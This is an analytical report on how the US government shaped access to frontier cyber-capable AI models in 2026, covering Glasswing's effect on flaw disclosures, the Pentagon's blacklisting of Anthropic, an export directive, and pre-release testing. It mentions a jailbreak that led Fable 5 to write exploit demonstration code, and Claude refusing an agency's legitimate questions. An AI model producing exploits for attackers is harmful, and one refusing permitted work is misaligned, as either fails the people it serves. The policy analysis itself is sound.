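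Over the six months after the launch, disclosures at the Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. The average Glasswing firm had been disclosing 29 flaws a month, so the increase was about 36 a month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which could do above-average damage, rose by about 150%. Flaws that the firms said they had found themselves rose from about 4 a month to 32, which is good evidence that the model helped their own teams.

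Mosk also found no slowdown in how quickly software makers fixed flaws. He used flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, which records when it tells a software maker about a flaw and when the fix comes out. The estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But they cover only flaws that software makers had fixed and disclosed, so a growing backlog of unfixed flaws would not show up.

The "Chinese and Russian firms" in Mosk's summary are almost entirely Chinese, since the nine Russian firms added only ten flaws. Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison group. Most are far smaller than the Glasswing firms, and they disclose flaws under stricter national rules. Mosk therefore made a second comparison with 26 large firms outside China. It had to stop in May because some of them might have joined Glasswing after that.

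| Outcome at Glasswing firms | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40% |
| Share exploited within one month | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% | No clear change |
| Share exploited within three months | No clear change | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| Number exploited within three months | Too few Chinese cases for a reliable estimate | No clear change |

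The 40% figure covers only the first two months after the launch. The rise relative to the Chinese firms was smaller at first, about 27% in the first month of access and 68% in the second, so the shorter period could explain much of the gap between 40% and 120%.

Another difficulty is that the Glasswing firms had access to models other than Mythos. By August four of the 13 (Cisco, CrowdStrike, IBM and Palo Alto Networks) were also in OpenAI's partner programme, and Chinese firms could not use OpenAI's models either. Those models, or newer versions of Claude, may have caused some of the later increase. The study is therefore stronger evidence of the effect of early access to frontier models in general than of Mythos Preview alone.

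The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall just because firms disclose more flaws. If firms disclose 500 flaws and attackers exploit 7, the share is 1.4%. If a model helps the firms disclose 1,000 and attackers still exploit 7, the share falls to 0.7% without any reduction in attacks. Mosk found roughly this pattern at the Glasswing firms. Of the flaws they disclosed each month, attackers exploited about 6.5 within three months of publication, both before and after the launch.

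Mosk calls the decline in the share "suggestive rather than established". His counts can rule out a doubling of exploited flaws, but not a moderate rise or fall. Publishing so many more flaws did not visibly help attackers. It is too early to tell whether attackers would have found the repaired flaws later, because many attacks seen in 2026 probably used flaws they had discovered before the launch.

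Independent researchers, who often earn bounties by reporting flaws to software makers, did not have Mythos but also changed what they worked on. A researcher whose work in 2024 had all been on Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch than one with no such background. Part of this difference may come from a decline that had begun earlier, and for most of those affected it meant about one fewer flaw every two years. These researchers found more flaws in other companies' software, which spread some of the benefit to those companies. Meanwhile, newcomers sent the Glasswing firms so many reports that the total from outside researchers roughly tripled.

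Mosk's results fit the companies' figures only loosely. Thirty-six extra flaws a month at each of 13 firms is about 470 a month, while Anthropic reported more than 10,000 serious ones in the first month. Anthropic's count covered about 50 partners and included flaws not yet published. Companies also often fix flaws in their own online services without publishing them, since customers have nothing to install. Mozilla's tenfold increase compares what two AI models found in one product, whereas Mosk counted every disclosed flaw, including those found without AI.

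Mosk notes that the research group Epoch AI found a similar jump in serious flaws at 21 large technology firms after the launch. This confirms that the increase appears in public records, but it doesn't separately test the cause. The figures make it very likely that the programme helped large firms find many more flaws. They don't show how many of the firms' customers installed the patches, which customers such as hospitals must do to be protected.

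### Who is left out, and whether a government would choose better

Anthropic estimated that, for most of its new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people they reach is sensible, because fixing one browser protects everyone who installs the update. But it disadvantages small organisations. If 5,000 water companies each serve 20,000 people, they serve 100 million in total, yet none would qualify alone. They benefit when their software suppliers join the programme, but they get no help with their own settings or with programs that only they use.

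Independent researchers could not use Mythos Preview under Glasswing. OpenAI accepts individuals, but some researchers work under pseudonyms and may not want to share personal information. Chinese manufacturers are excluded too, which can hurt people outside China. Mosk notes that the flaws attackers exploit in Chinese products are mostly in routers and cameras, which the attackers use in large networks of infected devices. The owners of those devices, and the victims of attacks launched from them, may live anywhere.

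Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the federal government to identify its most important systems and negotiate access for the organisations that protect them. Officials could use classified intelligence to do this and have no reason to prefer recipients that will become good customers. The government already has a role in selecting trusted partners under Executive Order 14409.

The government's record in 2026 is less encouraging. Two months after the April dispute, the administration approved only about 20 customers for GPT-5.6 Sol, shortly after Anthropic had expanded Glasswing to about 200. CISA, the agency best placed to represent hospitals and water companies, was also understaffed.

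A government would probably do better at identifying neglected sectors than at approving each customer. It could tell developers, for example, that small water companies need help and share what it knows about the threats to them, while developers continued to check accounts and watch for misuse. Officials would then have less opportunity to reserve a model for themselves, but they would have to disclose more about those threats than intelligence agencies usually like to.

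## Government orders, requests and procurement pressure

The American government can affect who uses a model without running an access programme. It can stop buying from a developer and make its suppliers stop too, use export law to bar foreigners from using a model, or ask the developer to limit access. Between late February and late June 2026, the Trump administration blacklisted Anthropic, barred foreigners from the company's two newest models, and asked OpenAI to restrict a launch to approved customers.

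### The dispute over military terms

The blacklisting of Anthropic began as a contract dispute and had little to do with hacking. Judge Rita Lin sets out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon's terms allowed offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

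In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every limit and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law had not foreseen. The talks broke down in February:

- **24 February:** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.
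- **26 February:** Amodei refused in a public statement.
- **27 February:** President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and wrote that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.
- **3 March:** Hegseth signed the formal designation, which rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology lead.
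- **4 March:** Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said "we are very close here".

Hegseth's announcement would have forced a company that makes parts for military aircraft to drop Claude entirely, even if it used Claude only for payroll. The formal designation is narrower because it concerns work for the government. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the part still in force may require contractors to identify and report where they use Anthropic's products in such work, and to stop if the Pentagon tells them to. The law firm expects the outcome of disputes over payroll and similar tasks to depend on the details of each case.

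### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth used two laws with similar purposes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It won one case and lost the other.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
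| Court | Federal district court, Northern California | Federal appeals court, D.C. Circuit |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2 to 1, 25 September |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because contract talks had failed |

Judge Lin found that the government had retreated from most of its reasoning. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, nobody disputed that Anthropic had no access to a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot inspect. Its remaining argument was that it had lost "trust" in Anthropic, partly because the company had criticised it in the press.

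The D.C. Circuit judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA also required a bad motive.

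The record before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California appears to weaken both pieces of evidence. The refusals apparently took place at the Centers for Disease Control, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the operation, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

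The Pentagon still has a reasonable argument for excluding Claude from some systems. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writes that the military can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. If a subcontractor builds Claude into targeting software and the model refuses a command in battle, soldiers could die. Cancelling the Pentagon's own contract with Anthropic wouldn't remove that software. But this doesn't justify barring civilian agencies from using Claude, or a parts maker from using it for payroll. The majority's reasoning could also apply to every developer, since they all train their own models and any model may refuse a request.

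Lin's account of the motive fits the events better. An official who truly feared sabotage probably would not threaten to force the suspected saboteur to keep supplying the military. Michael wrote the memo behind the designation, and the day after Hegseth signed it, Michael told Amodei that a deal was close. He probably would not have done so if he had feared sabotage.

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic remains in force for now. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Samuel Morse wrote in Lawfare's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed three major rulings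 in favour of the executive since 2018. The same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's products were "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### Agencies that wanted Mythos anyway

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about five weeks after the designation, and agencies soon began asking the White House budget office whether they could use it. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reports one administration official's claim that every agency except the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's products. The official cited the Energy Department, which worries about Chinese attacks on the power grid and has no interest in autonomous weapons. A second official accused Anthropic of using fear to win friends in government and said the tactic was working.

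The NSA was using Mythos by late April, even though the agency is part of the Pentagon. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the rest of the Pentagon could still use Claude during the lawsuits, but on the old terms and without the latest versions. The designation therefore left the military with older models and the restrictions it had objected to.

The designation may have worked better as a warning to other developers than as pressure on Anthropic. OpenAI and Google both accepted "all lawful purposes" for classified work, although each says its agreement respects the same two limits that Anthropic wanted. If that is true, the dispute was less about what the military could do than about who would decide. Anthropic did not change its position, despite telling the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. In April, the judges refused to suspend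 the designation and called this a "relatively contained risk" to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to Glasswing partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from both models.

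Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. American export rules already treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a kind of export, which may be why the directive covered them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had cited "national security authorities" but had given no specific details of their concern in their letter.

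The directive took effect immediately. Because Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider and a Glasswing partner, found the jailbreak that prompted the directive. It made Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alarmed the administration, and that officials were also worried about Chinese access to Mythos.

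The directive suited neither concern well. An American criminal could use a jailbreak of Fable 5 just as easily as a foreign one, so a ban based on nationality would have left part of the danger in place if Anthropic had been able to apply it as written. The jailbreak was also little reason to restrict Mythos 5, whose users were already trusted to work with fewer safeguards. Worry about China better explains why Mythos 5 was included, but the directive also cut off partners in allied countries.

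Anthropic later tested how much the jailbreak added to what people could already do. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models such as GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model tested, including Anthropic's small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and also concluded that they involved defensive work rather than mass exploitation. If Kimi K2.7 could do the same thing, barring foreigners from Fable 5 would not have kept this ability from Chinese hackers.

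### How the models came back

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Switched off for everyone | Switched off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Commerce approves a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Commerce lifts the controls; approved American organisations have access |
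| 1 July | Available again worldwide | Anthropic still discussing access for other Glasswing partners with the government |

The more dangerous model returned before Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce letter of 26 June did not mention any change for Fable 5. This sequence makes some sense, because officials could check a short list of organisations but not the public.

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's testers did not think the original safeguards were weak.

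Besides a new classifier, the government got Anthropic's promise to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them about significant jailbreaks, and set aside computing capacity for government research. Anthropic was already doing some of this and would probably have offered some of the rest without the directive. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the controls had ended.

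The directive, which was meant to protect national security, also took Mythos 5 away from parts of the NSA. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* cited two unnamed people, one of whom thought the agency might still have earlier versions under separate arrangements. An American official told The Economist's defence editor that the agency's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, had lost Mythos because their permission to use it came through Glasswing.

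### Was it right to act so quickly?

Officials have said little publicly about why they acted. A Commerce spokesman said only that the department had worked to keep America's lead in AI "while safeguarding our security". But there is a good argument for moving quickly. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service, so it had a commercial reason to keep quiet about the jailbreak, which made its warning more credible. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. If the jailbreak had worked for many kinds of attack, criminals could have collected exploits while officials investigated, and kept them after the model was switched off.

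An emergency order to switch off AI models can be justified at first but soon become a mistake. As an invented example, suppose officials believe there is a 5% chance that the jailbreak is serious enough for the models to do 100 units of harm a day if left on. Switching them off does 3 units of harm a day. The expected harm from leaving them on is 0.05 × 100 = 5 units a day, so officials should switch them off even though the jailbreak is probably minor. If tests then reduce the chance to 1%, the expected harm falls to 1 unit a day, and officials should let the models back on.

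Officials were right not to take Anthropic's word that the jailbreak was minor, but they could have run their own comparison with other models in days. The controls lasted 18 days, and urgency can explain the first few but hardly all of them.

The security experts sent their letter against the controls on 14 June. Alex Stamos organised it, and nearly 150 people eventually signed it. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reports that the signatories said Chinese models were only months behind and that China's government probably had better ones in private. They also asked for an open, scientific process for judging such risks in future. They thought the directive hurt defenders more than attackers, who could switch to another model and had no reason to obey American rules.

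Moussouris also argued that Anthropic could not stop the model from writing code that demonstrates a flaw without making it less useful to defenders. Security teams write such code to confirm that a flaw is real and to check that a patch works. The new classifier partly proved her right, since it blocks harmless work more often.

The experts have the stronger argument about this jailbreak. Still, most defenders had had Fable 5 for only three days and kept Opus 4.8, so the shutdown probably did limited damage to their work. Glasswing partners lost more because their model was better at finding flaws. Nobody seems to have measured how many flaws went unfixed during those 18 days.

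The administration's treatment of a critic makes its judgement harder to trust. Anthropic had brought in a well-known security researcher to assess Amazon's findings. The researcher had helped the Defense Department create a programme that rewards people for reporting flaws. Axios reports that officials then called the researcher a "radical Democrat", but the researcher's politics had no bearing on whether other models could find the same flaws.

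### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day Commerce approved the limited return of Mythos 5. At the administration's request, OpenAI restricted the model to approved customers, whom it did not name. The restriction lasted until July.

The request had no obvious legal force. Executive Order 14409 had made government review voluntary, and officials had not finished working out the procedure. According to AsiaOne, OpenAI said that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross the company's own risk threshold. OpenAI restricted the model even though its own rules would have let it sell Sol more widely.

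OpenAI may have shared some of the government's concern. It said it was phasing the release partly because other tools could make the model more dangerous than expected. But it had also just seen the government force Anthropic to withdraw two models, and refusing would have been risky. OpenAI called the restriction a temporary step towards wider release "in the coming weeks" and said that government approval of customers should not become the default. The White House said it was collaborating with AI companies on the challenges of a fast-growing technology.

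A request like this is much easier for a developer to accommodate than the directive. OpenAI could plan its launch around the restriction, while Anthropic had to withdraw working products from its customers overnight. The public has more reason to object to it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the administration was choosing who got the newest model company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." A business left off the list would have had trouble finding out why. In the April dispute over Mythos recipients, officials had also influenced who got a model without issuing a formal order.

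A developer can challenge an order in court, but the ruling may come too late to help. The D.C. Circuit took four weeks to decide whether to suspend the supply chain designation, and Judge Lin ruled almost six months after Hegseth signed it. An order that lasts 18 days can easily end before a judge rules on it. A developer that has agreed to a request seems to have less to challenge.

### What developers learn to disclose or conceal

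A developer watching the Pentagon dispute could reasonably decide to keep its doubts about military AI to itself, because the D.C. Circuit majority counted Anthropic's concerns as support for the designation. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing by 17 former officials, who argue that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to blacklisting. Such silence should worry the Pentagon too, because a general needs to know if a model makes mistakes when choosing targets, and the developer is often the first to find out.

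By contrast, announcing what Mythos could do helped Anthropic with the rest of the government. The two experiences encourage developers to advertise powerful abilities and say less about where their models are unreliable.

The June directive is more likely to affect reports of jailbreaks. A partner that finds the next jailbreak may tell only the developer, to avoid causing another shutdown. A developer could also let fewer outsiders test its safeguards, or forbid them from sharing their findings. Cooperation before the launch did not protect Anthropic. Anthropic says the American government, UK AISI and others spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The government still restricted the model three days after the release.

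Anthropic nonetheless responded by inviting more reports. It opened a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 and began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic proposes to score each jailbreak on four questions:

- How much does it add to what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into an attack?
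- How easily can other people find it?

Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first question because, according to Anthropic's evidence, other models could do the same things. If officials accepted such a scale, reporting a minor jailbreak would be less likely to take a product off the market. But the companies drafting the scale would benefit from low scores. Anthropic also promised to notify the government only of "significant" jailbreaks, which lets Anthropic decide which ones qualify.

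OpenAI's experience with Sol gives developers a reason to talk to officials privately before a launch. Such talks give the government time to prepare, but outsiders learn little about what the two sides discussed. The experience could also tempt a developer to play down its next model if it expects a frank description to bring another restriction. OpenAI, however, announced Astra's critical cyber capabilities before the release. This suggests that the events of June did not make developers afraid to disclose capabilities, but the evidence is weak because outsiders would not know about an ability that a developer had successfully hidden.

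## Government testing before release

Executive Order 14409 gives developers a regular way to talk to officials before a launch, and participation is voluntary. But ten days after President Trump signed the order, his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so developers may reasonably wonder what would happen if they refused to take part.

### What the order says

Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a review that would run roughly as follows:

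1. A developer approaches the government about a model it is still building and asks whether it counts as a covered frontier model.
2. Agencies measure the model's cyber abilities with a classified benchmark. The NSA's director decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, after consulting CISA and White House officials.
3. If it has, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
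4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model next. The aim is to make critical infrastructure more secure.
5. The developer releases the model more widely.

The 30 days in the order come before release to "other trusted partners", although press accounts often describe them as the time before public release. The order sets no length for the partners' own period, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

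The order doesn't say what should happen if the tests go badly. It states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But that sentence applies only to Section 3, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's control of exports. The administration's actions, including its June directive against Anthropic, don't contradict the order's text, although the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls them a "stark contradiction" of the order. They did make the review look less optional.

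Trump abandoned an earlier draft of the executive order, which had a 90-day window, in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Tech Jack Solutions relays news reports, unconfirmed by the White House, that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted 14 days and that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, formerly the president's AI adviser, lobbied Trump against the draft.

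### What each side gives and gets

| | Gives | Gets |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Early access to the model, answers about how it works, and perhaps some weeks of sales | Knowledge of threats, a say in choosing partners, and political cover |
| Government | Testers' time, secure computers and some of its classified findings | Warning, time to protect its own networks, a say in who gets the model next, and perhaps early use |

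The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a developer that takes part may face probing questions about its model's design, its training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It adds that federal systems holding this information could become a target for hackers. The order calls for protections against leaks and theft of intellectual property, but according to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, the order leaves the specifics for later, including safeguards for trade secrets and the model's parameters.

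Government testing before release could give a developer valuable political cover. If criminals later misuse the model, the developer can point out that federal agencies had it for a month and raised no objection. This is a disadvantage for officials, because they can no longer say that nobody warned them.

Whether a developer gains from taking part depends mainly on how much delay the review adds and what the developer expects to happen if it refuses. Suppose, for illustration, that each day of delay before a launch costs the developer 1 unit, while withdrawing a model already on sale costs 5 units a day because customers' work stops and some customers leave. An 18-day withdrawal like the one in June would then cost 90 units. If the review delays the launch by the full 30 days, taking part is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of such a withdrawal by more than 30/90, or 33 percentage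 points. If the review runs alongside the developer's own final tests and adds only 3 days, it needs to lower that chance by only a little over 3 points.

Officials can attract developers to testing by doing it quickly or by making refusal look dangerous. In June they made refusal look dangerous, whether or not they meant to. When OpenAI announced a restricted initial release of GPT-5.6 Sol, Altman called the restriction "bad news" and said his company was working with the government to reach general availability. The Center for American Progress cites a report of 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch, which followed the next day. It is fair to call this approval a licence, but there is no public evidence that later models needed the same permission.

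### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, which sets out how the review works. They met the deadline, but the White House did not publish the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official who said that even when things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

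*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies on 4 August. The publicly known details of its contents come from unnamed people who spoke to Axios. They said the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Officials from several offices would take part in the review.

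Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives more accurate results. For example, a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished AISI's range twice as often as the first one. However, a developer that learns of a problem days before launch has little time to fix it.

### The lawsuit

The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records, and sued on 1 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that the order classifies only the benchmark, and that models are already undergoing a review whose rules outsiders cannot examine.

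On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The government did supply an index of what it was withholding. The little-known site behind Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises it:

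- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government cites as the record covering its legal authority
- 28 messages to AI developers, dated 25 June to 17 September, that identify partners cleared to use a covered model before release

If the summary is accurate, officials began clearing partners five weeks before the framework was finished. The first message is dated the day before OpenAI announced Sol and the Commerce Department approved the limited return of Mythos 5.

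The government also says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists it had received, which suggests that developers propose customers and officials approve them. A rural hospital that isn't a customer might therefore never be considered, although another part of the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such models where appropriate.

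Confidentiality is a reasonable ground for withholding customer lists, but it hardly applies to the framework. The government relies partly on an exemption for classified information to withhold that document. But the official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified, and the government went through it with a group of companies. Officials may have classified parts of it, or the companies' representatives may have had security clearances. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's claims by 6 November.

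It is also unclear which developers take part. According to Forlini, Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. OpenAI had shown officials GPT-5.6, and Anthropic had promised earlier access to its most capable models. All of this predates the framework, so it doesn't show that any of them joined. The last messages date from two weeks after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, but the index doesn't name the models they concern.

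### The American testers

CAISI was testing models before the order. The Congressional Research Service describes earlier agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave its parent institute, NIST, access to major new models before and after public release. The agreements didn't require anyone to publish the results and didn't cover other frontier developers. Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar commitments in May 2026. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the order then gave the final decision on covered models to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST. NIST's director consults on the design of the process.

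CAISI receives $10 million a year, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). That is 1% of the value OpenAI put on its September commitment to defenders. In April the administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then.

CAISI has also stopped publishing its research. In June Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told it to halt publication until the order took effect, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). The Standing says the centre had published more than 40 evaluations by then, but that is probably the number it had completed, including some of unreleased models. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports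 in August. By November, three months after the framework was finished, the Associated Press reported that the centre was still not publishing, so waiting for the framework can't fully explain the halt.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think the connection could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen, but as long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has softened its findings.

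### The British comparison

UK AISI's budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's. Computing time is a small part of the cost of a good test. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $2,000, at the median of $168 per run. The main expense is presumably paying people who can design a realistic network, get the best out of a model and notice when it cheats.

AISI often gets models before release and sometimes tests them with their safeguards off. It publishes success rates, the number of attempts, costs and its own mistakes. Readers of the Zero Energy results know that a misconfigured router made the test easier, so they can give the score less weight. If a classified benchmark had the same fault, a developer might face a month's review and never learn why. AISI can publish this kind of detail without giving away the solutions to its tests.

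British testers also depend on developers. The configuration problem with GPT-5.5 kept AISI from checking how well OpenAI's final safeguards worked. British testing has some ties to intelligence work too, since the NCSC, which helped review the design of Zero Energy, is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. But AISI publishes its results, whereas the American order directs agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

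### How the review could fail

CAISI can test only what developers give it. A developer that disliked a finding could hand over its next model late, or refuse to supply a version with weaker safeguards. There is no evidence that any developer has done this, but the possibility gives testers a reason to be tactful in reporting what they find.

Developers can also influence the testers' funding. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more support, and its proposal for federal AI law would make the centre the government's main evaluator of frontier models. The proposal would also turn recent and pending state AI laws into federal law and then override the states. OpenAI may be right to seek more support for CAISI, since more money would make the centre a better tester. OpenAI would probably also prefer a civilian tester that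 needs its cooperation to an intelligence agency that wants its models.

The NSA has the opposite bias, because it wants models early and a low benchmark threshold would make more of them qualify for review. The order allows limits on how the government uses a model during those 30 days. The reported framework includes access logs, but these restrain the NSA only if someone outside the agency reads them.

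A tester that needs developers' goodwill will tend to judge too few models dangerous, and an agency that wants to use the models may judge too many dangerous. If both test the same model and can see and challenge each other's results, they could correct some of these errors.

The government has a weaker case for keeping the rules secret than for keeping the test tasks secret. Without helping anyone cheat on the benchmark, it could publish how long a review lasts, who takes part, how a developer can dispute a result and what agencies may do with the model. Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* raises the further problem that a company that officials never briefed would find it hard to decide whether to join.

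Officials could also use their say over early access to favor allies. The Center for American Progress describes hypothetical cases in which they secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leave out the Democratic National Committee, or delay one company's model while approving a competitor's. No public evidence suggests that either has happened. But the records the government is withholding include messages that could show whether either has, and in August a federal judge found that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic to punish it for its criticism.

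### Proposed repairs, and the case for less review

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside experts can catch its errors. It proposes adding federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and expert staff, and they don't rely on developers' money because their contracts restrict work for others. Agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services.

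Under this plan, though, the Defense Department would choose the assessors, and it already pays them. They would be more independent of Anthropic and OpenAI than of the NSA, which is part of that department. They could probably spot a faulty benchmark, but they would be in a weaker position to complain if the NSA used a model for spying during the review.

The Federation also proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. One criterion might be that an organisation runs a water system and can install an urgent patch within a week. A small water company could then see whether it qualified, and a reporter could ask why a partner with no such role was on the list. This would make favouritism harder without lengthening any review, so it looks like the better of the two proposals.

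Some critics want a compulsory review. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, said that developers "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily", according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*. The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary review could leave gaps if major developers decline to join, if the criteria cover too few models or if the review period is too short.

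People who want less review worry about delay. The order opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". There is also a security argument for releasing cyber-capable models quickly, because a hospital can't use a model to check its systems while only the government has it. The best closed models lead open-weight ones by 4 to 7 months. A 30-day review uses up 14% to 25% of that lead before any outside defender can start work, and the 90 days in the earlier draft would have used up 42% to 74%.

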